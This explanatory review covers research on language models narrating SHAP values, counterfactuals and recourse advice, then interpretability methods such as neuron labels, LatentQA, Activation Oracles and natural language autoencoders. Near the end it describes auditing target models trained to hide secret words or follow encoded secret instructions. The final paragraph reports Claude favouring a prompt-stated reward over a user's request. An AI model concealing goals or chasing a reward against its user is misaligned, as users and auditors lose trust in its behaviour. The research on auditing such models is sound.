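The participants played the role of patients, so the study shows that people can get recommendations from the chatbot, but not whether the recommendations would improve anyone's health. It also had no comparison group given ordinary counterfactuals, so it can't show how much the language model added.

Medical advice has a further problem, because changing the model's output can get an applicant a loan but doesn't by itself make a patient's heart healthier. One participant asked the chatbot how to improve their walking to reduce the risk of heart disease. Difficulty walking may predict heart disease because it is sometimes a symptom, in which case walking better would lower the model's risk score more than the actual risk.

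### A true reason and a second refusal

The most direct test of advice is *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), which had 20 language models explain refusals by seven written rule systems. Four control access to documents, code or computing resources, and three cover US food assistance, student aid and public housing. In most of the experiments, the language model read the rules itself and worked out why they led to a refusal, so it wasn't narrating a separate explanation method. But the decisions came from written rules rather than an opaque prediction model, so a program can calculate exactly which changes would reverse each one.

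In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, cited the correct regulation but gave only the assets as the reason. A family that followed this explanation would bring its assets under the limit, apply again and be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls the missing quality recourse validity. Let $x$ be the refused request and $D$ the decision. Let $\Delta$ be the features that the explanation gives as reasons, leaving out whatever the person is asking for, such as the type of student aid. The explanation is valid if

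$$\exists\, y:\quad D(y) = \text{allow} \quad\text{and}\quad y_j = x_j \ \text{ for every feature } j \notin \Delta$$

It must be possible to reverse the decision by changing only the named features. If several reasons are each enough for a refusal, the explanation has to name at least one feature from each. In the invented loan application, the 48-month term and the low savings are each enough for a refusal with everything else fixed, so an explanation that names only one of them fails.

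When several reasons for refusal applied, 37% of the explanations that fully cited a true reason still left the person refused. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure was 79%. Explanations became less useful as the number of independent reasons grew, with a smaller percentage of them valid on average.

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 99 |
| 3 | 33 | 98 |
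| 4 or more | 12 | 84 |

The small models had 8 to 21 billion parameters, and the frontier group included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The best models have nearly solved the easier cases, but cases with four or more reasons remain difficult. Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their overall rates from 40–77% to 89–99%.

Ordinary accuracy checks miss this failure because every statement in the explanation can be true. Arunkumar asked three LLM judges whether the stated reasons were correct, and they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.62 at separating valid from invalid explanations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score rose to 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the named facts would work. A weaker judge scored only 0.67 on that question, so the better question also requires a capable judge.

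The accuracy scores for SHAP narrations have a similar gap, since advice to shorten the loan could score 100% while leaving out the savings.

### Trying the advice before sending it

Recourse validity is a lenient standard because an explanation passes if some change to the named features would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar therefore also tested the advice as written. A language model listed each change an explanation proposed, with its new value, and a program applied those changes to the request and reran the rules.

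The main version of this test prompted three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change. More than 80% of their explanations proposed a usable change, but following the advice reversed the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time. Asking for advice didn't make their explanations more valid than asking why the request had failed.

The version closest to narration gave these models the smallest set of facts that the person would need to change. The advice then worked 30% to 69% of the time, which is better but still poor given that a program had already found the answer. One reason may be that the prompt gave only the current value of each fact, so the model had to choose the new value. In the loan example, the model would be told that the 48-month term had to change but might recommend 36 months instead of 24. A full counterfactual includes the new values, so a narrator that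 receives one should make fewer such mistakes, though this experiment can't show how many fewer.

Larger models narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another version, 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, explained the refusal directly to the person, and their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases. These figures are somewhat uncertain because nobody checked by hand how accurately the language model had extracted the proposed changes.

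Two prompts did make explanations more valid. One asked the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised validity by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%, though most small models' explanations also cited more irrelevant facts. The other prompt supplied every reason, as worked out by a program, and the three small models then averaged 95% validity.

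A lender could run the same test on its letters, since it owns the prediction model. If a letter recommended only a 24-month loan, a program would change that one value, get a risk of 56% and block the letter. If the letter offered alternatives, the program would have to try each one separately, a step missing from the test of the 41-year-old man. The test takes little computation, but it can't detect that the applicant will empty their checking account to save, or that the lender will retrain the model next spring. The lender could address retraining by promising to honour the advice for a fixed period.

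Some people need to hear that no change would help, and a narrator that always ends with an encouraging next step would mislead them. Research on recourse, which Arunkumar summarizes, limits advice to changes a person can make and tries to prove when none would help. In the three benefit systems, facts that applicants can't change, such as age, citizenship or certain past convictions, were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the cases with several reasons. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants. The study didn't measure whether the language models told people that nothing would help.

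### What the law asks for

As worded, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but doesn't guarantee them advice that works. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that this right extends to credit scoring, education and employment. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A letter that correctly names the length of the loan and the low savings could arguably meet this requirement without telling the applicant to change both.

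US credit rules also focus on reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, and the official guidance advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This advice is sensible for readability, but Arunkumar notes that it can leave an applicant without recourse. If five facts are each enough for a refusal, an applicant who fixes the four listed in the refusal letter will still be refused because of the fifth.

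## What happens when the explanation cannot answer a follow-up question?

Applicants who learn which factors counted against them often have another question, such as what would happen if they opened one more account. If the narrator has only a SHAP table, many of these questions are out of scope, meaning the table lacks the information to answer them. A language model can still write a fluent answer, and a reader can guess one from the table.

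Suppose a model (A) predicts the risk of default from one feature, the number of credit accounts. Applicants with 0, 1, 2 and 3 accounts are equally common. The table shows the predictions of A and of two other models that a lender might have trained instead.

| | 0 accounts | 1 account | 2 accounts | 3 accounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
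| Model C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under model A, an applicant with one account has a predicted risk of 0.3 and a SHAP value of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A narrator could faithfully write that having one account lowered the risk by 10 percentage points compared with the average. The applicant might conclude that more accounts would lower it further. One more account would lower the risk to 0.2, but two more would raise it to 0.6.

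A narrator can't work out either result from the value −0.1. Model B gives the same applicant the same prediction and SHAP value, but under model B one more account doubles the risk and two more reduce it. A narrator that has only the SHAP value can't tell which model it is describing. Nor does a value of zero mean that the number of accounts makes no difference. Under model C, the applicant's value is 0, but one more account would cut the risk from 0.4 to 0.1.

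### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this ambiguity affects every attribution method that is additive (they call it complete) and linear. When a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the value it would get in a model with only that feature's effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

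Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution a feature could receive, and any way the prediction could respond when the feature moves a certain distance up or down, some model has both. For example, a feature can have an attribution of −0.1 in one model whose prediction rises with the feature and in another whose prediction falls. Anyone who infers the direction from the attribution alone will give the same answer for both models and be wrong about one.

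Now take any rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether the prediction rises or falls. Let $s_{\text{rise}}$ be the rule's lowest chance of being right among all the models where it rises, and $s_{\text{fall}}$ its lowest chance among those where it falls. Then

$$s_{\text{rise}} + s_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and always answering "rises" reaches 1 + 0 = 1, so in the worst case a rule that uses the SHAP value can't do better than one that ignores it.

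Part of the reason is that SHAP compares an applicant with everyone else, including people whose data is very different. If model A's prediction for people with three accounts rose from 0.6 to 1.0, the average would rise to 0.5 and our applicant's SHAP value would change from −0.1 to −0.2. The applicant's own prediction would stay the same, and so would the effect of having one account more or fewer.

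The theorems apply to model types that can produce functions made of connected straight lines, as neural networks can. A random forest predicts in steps, so it doesn't strictly meet this condition, but the accounts example has the same problem with steps alone. A more serious objection is that the theorems describe the worst case, and nobody trains a model to be as misleading as possible. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. For a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

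They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and moved individual features up and down by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying which direction raised the output and whether the feature had much effect. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as LIME, could do better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

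Linear models are an exception, because a reader who knows a feature's average can work out its weight from the SHAP value. For extremely small changes, the model's gradient also gives a reliable answer, though SHAP still may not. Neither exception helps an applicant who wants to know how two more accounts would change model A's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's survival results. The applicant under model C shows why that doesn't follow. Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature instead, which takes four runs for the accounts question.

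### Matching the question to the explanation

Plotting those four runs gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the prediction for one person changes as one feature varies and the rest of their record stays fixed. The table compares the answers that ICE curves, SHAP values and counterfactuals can each support.

| Question | SHAP values | Counterfactual | ICE curve |
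|---|---|---|---|
| Which features counted most? | yes, compared with the average | no | no |
| What if I had two more accounts? | no | only if it shows exactly that change | yes |
| What should I change to be accepted? | no | yes, with all its changes together | yes, if one feature is enough |
| Is this true for everyone? | no | no | no |
| How sure is the model? | no | no | no |
| Does this feature cause default? | no | no | no |

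A "yes" to a question about whether a change would help means only that the model would accept the changed record. The change can still be poor advice. Combining two ICE curves is also risky. In the earlier loan example, a 24-month term alone lowered the risk from 70% to 56%, and higher savings alone lowered it to 61%. Adding the two effects gives 47%, but the model predicted 44% with both changes.

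The last three questions call for other evidence. To find out whether an effect holds for everyone, a developer has to look at many applicants. Even in model A, the same feature has a negative value for people with one or two accounts and a positive value for people with none or three. A predicted risk of 0.3 doesn't measure how sure the model is, but the lender could check how many past applicants with similar predictions defaulted. That would at least show whether such predictions are usually right. The question about causes is about borrowers, not the model. Closing an account might improve someone's score without making them any more able to repay.

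### Nine people and three charts

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation lacks the information they want. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. A neural network had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31, below the 50 needed for a higher credit limit. The participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and ICE curves, one at a time. For each, they had to say which features mattered most, whether a particular feature's value had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that feature increased, and how Alex could reach 50.

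No single explanation could answer all four questions. The participants generally read the charts correctly, but when the charts didn't contain the answer, they usually made an assumption about how the chart worked and derived an answer from it rather than concluding that they couldn't tell.

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a feature's contribution shows what will happen if it increases | 4 of 9 |
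| SHAP | the signs show which way to change the features | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | the features that must change were the most important | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | the direction of a change shows whether the present value helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
| ICE | the steepest or most striking curve belongs to the most important feature | 9 of 9 |
| ICE | the position on the curve shows whether the present value helped or hurt | 6 of 9 |
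| ICE | the same curve applies to other applicants | 9 of 9 |

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term from software design. An explanation omits how it was made, which does no harm until someone asks a question whose answer depends on what was left out. One participant reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex should increase them. To see the mistake, the participant needed to know that SHAP compares Alex with an average applicant and never tests a higher value.

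The researchers next showed all three explanations side by side, so the missing information was on the screen. This didn't reliably help. Participants tended to settle on one chart and use it for everything. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

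A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation had the same weakness. One participant read about SHAP values and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information but hadn't mentioned that the earlier conclusion was wrong. The interviews can't show how common this is, because they covered only nine people, who all saw the dashboard before the chatbot. They suggest, though, that answering a question and correcting a misreading are separate tasks.

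### Naming the limit and filling the gap

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, called Explanation Navigator, that does both. GPT-5.1 works out what the user wants to know and compares it with a short description of the explanation on the screen. People wrote these descriptions in advance. Each one covers the explanation's purpose, how a program produces it and what nobody should conclude from it. The entry for SHAP, for example, warns that the chart "does not predict what happens if you change your factors". If the question is out of scope, the chatbot explains why, runs a more suitable method and presents the result. For the applicant under model A, a good answer in this style would be:

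> Your SHAP value compares your predicted risk with the average, so it can't show how having more accounts would change that risk. Rerunning the model gives a risk of 20% with two accounts and 60% with three.

In an online study, 316 people each received either a SHAP chart or ICE curves. One group had only the chart and a brief note on what it showed, another had a chatbot that only stated the chart's limits, and the third had the full chatbot. Everyone practised on two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new ones without a chatbot. Six of the ten questions were out of scope, and the correct response to these was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

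| Questions | Chart only | Limits stated | Limits stated, other explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, in scope | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| SHAP, out of scope | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| ICE, out of scope | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

Stating the explanation's limits raised scores on out-of-scope questions by 21.0 percentage points for SHAP and 17.9 for ICE. Also supplying a suitable explanation added another 16.0 and 26.3 points, for total gains of 37.0 and 44.2. All the differences were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing which explanation answers the question helps people understand why the first chart couldn't.

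The full version also raised scores on the in-scope questions, by 12.8 points for SHAP and 13.4 for ICE. Those scores would have fallen if the chatbots had simply taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. But the chatbot groups had an advantage over the group with the chart alone, because they spent about six minutes longer on the study and were told to look for the chart's limits. No group in the online study had a chatbot that supplied other explanations without stating limits, so the evidence against that design comes only from the interviews. Even with the full version, people were wrong on more than a third of the out-of-scope questions a few minutes later.

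The paper's overall scores for SHAP are inconsistent with its other figures. Four in-scope and six out-of-scope questions should give averages of 44.3% for the chart alone and 71.6% for the full version, but the paper reports 49.3% and 76.0%. The full version's gain over the chart alone is about 27 points either way.

### Decline, calculate or answer from general knowledge

A narrator that gets an out-of-scope question has three honest options. Here they are for the applicant who asks about two more accounts.

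| Option | Possible answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "The SHAP values can't answer that." | The applicant still wants to know and may guess. |
| Run another method | "With three accounts, the model predicts a risk of 60%." | The narrator may choose the wrong method or misreport the result. |
| Use general knowledge and say so | "Lenders often see several new accounts as a warning sign, but I haven't checked this model." | The general belief may not hold for this model. |

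Declining is better than inventing an answer, but it can make the explanation seem less detailed. People in Xuan and colleagues' middle group, whose chatbot only stated the limits of the SHAP chart, rated the chart as less detailed than people who saw the same chart without a chatbot. The full version of the chatbot removed this effect.

For questions about the model's behaviour, running another method is clearly the best choice when one exists, but the narrator has to choose an appropriate one. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the 1,251 questions put to the full version and found that it had picked an appropriate tool for 83%. If an applicant asks about two more accounts and the narrator answers with a chart of the most important features, the applicant will be misled even if every number is correct.

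Out-of-scope questions made up 77.5% of the questions people asked the two chatbots, as sorted by a language model. That share is probably higher than it would be among real applicants, because the study encouraged people to explore the chatbots' limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, sorted by hand 358 questions from conversations about explanations of image classifiers. Of these, 168 were about the explanation itself, 87 were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is, and 103 went further. One person asked how the model would classify an animal if its most distinctive parts were hidden.

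A language model can reasonably use general knowledge to answer basic questions, such as what a deep learning model is, because no explanation method computes those answers. But finding out how a classifier responds when parts of an animal are hidden requires running it on such a picture. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that answers from its training and the conversation, without running anything new. Three annotators checked 60 answers, 30 from this system and 30 from LLaVA-1.5, the model it was built on.

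| Question type | LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts | 70% correct | 83% correct |
| The explanation provided | 77% correct | 87% correct |
| Questions that go further | 70% correct | 80% correct |

Each percentage is based on only ten answers, and current models know far more about machine learning than LLaVA-1.5 did. Even so, a textbook question isn't automatically safe for a current model. In one conversation the researchers generated for training, the model was asked about the limitations of an explanation method called Grad-CAM and replied that there were none. They trained a detector to remove such errors, but it classified only 79.5% of test sentences correctly.

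Saying where an answer comes from matters more as questions move away from definitions. Narrators tend to fill gaps with claims that sound reasonable, and one such claim, that a second account adds risk, is false for model A. SimXAI, the system by Nguyen and colleagues, decides whether each question needs a tool and, if not, answers from the language model's own knowledge. When details are missing, it looks for them in the earlier conversation and then asks the user. But the published procedure has no step for declining to answer or for telling the user that an answer didn't come from a tool.

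### Do the answers keep what the tool returned?

SimXAI has 11 functions, including ones for what-if questions, the model's overall behaviour and its past performance, so it covers many more questions than a single SHAP table. None of the functions tests whether a feature causes anything in the real world. The system chose the right function for 86% of isolated questions. In longer conversations, where a user might ask only "And with two more?", it chose correctly for 92.5% of questions about a sentiment classifier and 96% of questions about a heart-rate model.

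Nguyen and colleagues separately tested whether the wording of answers preserved the tool's output without adding unsupported claims. The 71 questions came from synthetic conversations and asked for predictions, explanations, and facts about the model or its data. Roughly five answers failed. With so few questions, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 97%. The test excluded answers from the language model's own knowledge, which have no tool output to compare with.

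A small language model acting as judge agreed with the human verdicts about 90% of the time, which Nguyen and colleagues consider promising. This doesn't show that the judge can find the failures, because the human annotator passed more than 91% of the answers, and a judge that passed every answer would have agreed at least as often.

In a user study with 30 people, participants answered 92.1% of questions about a diabetes model correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original TalkToModel, which used the same explanation tools. The researchers had chosen questions that the tools could answer, so the study didn't test how either system handles questions that the tools can't answer.

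In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues took questions that people had asked about predictions of credit approval and diabetes risk, and compared the original system's template answers with answers from a GPT model (the paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). They prompted the model to rely only on the information supplied and not to invent anything. Experts rated the factual correctness of each of the 20 pairs of answers from 1 to 5.

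| Explanation behind the answer | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Text about the subject | 4.52 | 4.60 |

The model did well when it only had to rephrase text. Its counterfactual answers sometimes left out a condition, an error that makes advice fail. With SHAP values, it sometimes got the direction of the bars wrong. The system's charts were flipped so that positive bars always pointed to the good outcome, and although the prompt explained this, the model sometimes read the bars the usual way. Lay raters gave its SHAP answers 3.29, almost a point more than the experts did, and still preferred them to the templates.

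The exact ratings deserve little weight. The experts' agreement about factual correctness was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.018, where 1 is perfect), though it was somewhat better for SHAP, at 0.295. The SHAP figures also come from only five pairs of answers, and a technical fault hid some of the charts, so the researchers had to collect extra ratings. But a gap of 2.2 points on a five-point scale is hard to explain by disagreement alone, and the flipped bars are a concrete cause. The language model saw only a description of the chart. A developer can remove that source of error by telling the narrator in words whether each feature raised or lowered the risk, instead of describing a bar and giving a rule for reading it.

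## Can language models faithfully describe the inside of a neural network?

A SHAP table shows which inputs affected a prediction, but not how the network computed it. Some researchers now have language models describe the computation. As a neural network processes a text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each of these directions, called a feature, often corresponds to a single concept.

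A program can check prose about SHAP against a short table of correct claims, but nobody has such a table for a neuron. The two layers of faithfulness therefore merge, and researchers have to test a description's predictions directly on the network. If a neuron responds to words about chess, it should fire (produce a positive value) on those words and stay at zero on others. If the network also uses this neuron to process chess, changing the neuron's value should change the output.

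### A label for every neuron

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the predictive part of this test. Their work, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small language model that was already four years old. For each neuron:

1. GPT-4 read excerpts that activated the neuron, along with the activations, and wrote a short label.
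2. GPT-4 used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on a set of excerpts.
3. A program calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which became the label's score.

Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that even a bad label can score highly, because the score is based on only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

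Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 words in a collection of ten million, strongly on 200 words about chess and more weakly on 800 names of rivers. Given the strongest examples, GPT-4 writes "words about chess". To keep the example small, the table gives only the highest activation in each excerpt.

| Excerpts | Actual activations | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
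| Five random | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The correlation is 0.99, yet the label misses 80% of the words on which the neuron fires. A random excerpt could expose this, but rarely would. If each has 50 words, the chance that the five contain at least one of the river names is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{800}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{250} \approx 0.02$$

The score can also stay high when a label is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine the label "year 2000 and 2001" for a neuron that fires only on "2000". Half of the label is wrong, but the score would drop only if a random excerpt mentioned 2001.

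### Testing what a label predicts

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels they counted as scoring at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences chosen to expose both problems. They had GPT-3.5 list words that fit each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for words that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them.

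On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words its label covered (precision), and the label covered 50% of the words on which the neuron fired (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a sentence with "Wednesday" but not for one with "Thursday", and also fired for a sentence about Philadelphia.

These labels were among the best 0.6%, so the typical label is probably much worse. But the test was strict. It counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label that described only the strong activations would have lost points. The labels also clearly contained some information, since their combined score for precision and recall was 0.56, while labels assigned to random neurons scored 0.

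Even a label that predicts all of a neuron's activations doesn't show what the network uses the neuron for. To test how the network uses neurons, Huang and colleagues copied neuron values from one run of the network into another. For example, a network should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher records a neuron's value while the network processes the same sentence with the year 2000, then inserts that value into the run with 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

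The researchers ran these tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the relevant labels changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons that the researchers chose by measuring activations directly had a much larger effect, so relevant neurons did exist, but choosing neurons by their labels had missed them.

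The labels were only part of the problem. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough, and even when they chose the neurons well, they had to swap hundreds. If a network spreads a concept over that many neurons, no label for a single neuron can describe how the network uses that concept.

### Labels for features

Sparse autoencoders address this by looking for directions that combine many neurons. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct the activations accurately from a few features, whether or not a person can understand those features. The labels come afterwards, from much the same procedure Bills and colleagues used for neurons. A person or a language model reads the excerpts where a feature is most active and writes down what they have in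 common.

Predictive scoring therefore has the same weakness for features, because it can't distinguish what a feature does from something that merely occurs alongside it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" predicts the neuron's activations equally well in both cases.

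Intervening on a feature can provide better evidence that its label is right. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and activated a California feature instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the labels had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

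The features came from a replacement model trained to imitate Claude, so they may not match parts of Claude exactly. But the researchers observed the effect in Claude's own output, and a bad imitation would have been unlikely to predict it. The greater obstacle is the amount of human work this analysis takes for every prompt, so researchers also tried training language models to describe activations directly.

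### Asking questions about activations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes one such method, LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues. A target model processes a prompt meant to give it an attribute, such as a pirate persona. Another language model, the describer, receives the target's activations and a question, such as what tone the assistant has. Researchers know the answer from the prompt, so they can train the describer on many such examples.

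The describer is itself a language model, so it can supply facts from its own training. Suppose the target processes a text about the United States, and the describer correctly answers that the country's currency is the dollar. The describer may have decoded "dollar" from the target's activations. But it may have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency itself, in which case the answer is not evidence that the target encodes that fact.

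Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions from earlier work on subjects such as currencies, foods and athletes. They compared describers that received activations with the same language model given only the original text. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. Patchscopes is an earlier method that inserts one activation into a language model that has had no special training.

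| Method | What the answering model received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | activations for the whole text | 64% |
| Patchscopes | one activation | 38% |
| Ordinary prompt | the original text, no activations | 64% |
| Reconstruction | text rebuilt from the activations | 64% |

With Ministral 8B, the ordinary prompt did better than LatentQA (68% against 61%). These results show that this test can't establish whether LatentQA does more than recover the input text.

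### People who don't exist

Li and colleagues then built a test in which the target had learned something the describer hadn't. They trained target models on biographies of fictional people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. One version used attributes typical for each person's name, another shuffled them between people, and the last used made-up people and attributes. The describer received activations from prompts about a person and had to name that person's attributes. The averages over the six attributes are for a describer based on Llama.

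| Attributes the target had learned | Text only | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled between people | 1% | 4% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% |

LatentQA did well only when someone could guess the answer from the name. With activations from the shuffled target, the describer's answers matched the typical attributes more often than the ones the target had learned. This resembles narrators that replace an odd SHAP value with what common sense suggests, but here readers have no table that would reveal the error.

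The researchers also reversed the setup by training the describer, instead of the target, on the made-up people. A faithful describer should then have scored zero, because the target had no information about them. LatentQA still got 12% to 45% right, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since the describer had probably learned no more than ten options for each attribute, but guesses don't come from the target's activations either.

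### The case for Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, thought broader training might help. They trained describers, which they call oracles, on about a million examples. The examples combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the oracle received the activations of some words and had to predict the words before or after them.

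The oracle's prompt contains placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the target to the oracle's own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This scales $v$ to the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers of the target all have a similar strength.

The main tests used secrets that weren't written in the target's prompt. In one, researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another target received encoded secret instructions, which the oracle recovered 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

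Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test with fictional people. Li and colleagues' data weren't public, so Karvonen's group made their own version with shuffled attributes. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% with the full training. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the broader training made no clear difference for that model.

They also argue that low scores may be partly due to the target model. Their target models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The facts may not have been clearly present in the activations, in which case no describer could have found them. Results from Li and colleagues support this to some extent. In a follow-up with made-up people, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations) got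 only 18% to 38% right.

The oracle's results are good evidence that a describer can recover information that isn't in the text, but they don't justify trusting any single answer. An auditor who believed every secret word the oracle named would be wrong almost four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly and that they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

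*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate how likely an oracle's answer is to be right, again using secret words. If the auditor can list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one works best. If the auditor has a set of cases with known answers, the probability the oracle assigns to its answer, once rescaled on those cases, is as good a guide as asking it 20 times. Neither method suits an auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to look for.

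*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations and the use of activations from several layers at once, but reports that reconstructed text remains a problem in evaluating oracles. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make reconstruction part of the method. Their system rebuilds the source text from an activation, then has a separate language model answer questions about the rebuilt text. An auditor can read that text to see where an answer came from, which should make invented answers easier to spot. The method seems less suited to secrets that never appeared in the source text.

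### Turning the description back into numbers

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which are trained without questions or known answers. Each consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is accurate.

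If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always returning the average. Before the main training, the researchers teach the verbalizer to imitate summaries of the input text, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

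An explanation can score well and still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For instance, when the input was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular source that the input didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than specific details, and claims repeated across several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones.

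Removing true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the topic also hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. Naming the wrong Korean source can still help the reconstructor get close to the original activation, so training may reward the error. Šekrst and Geld object more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what it does.

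Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by editing them and checking whether the model's output changed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet about a rabbit, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, Claude had learned from its prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and gave them even though the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers.

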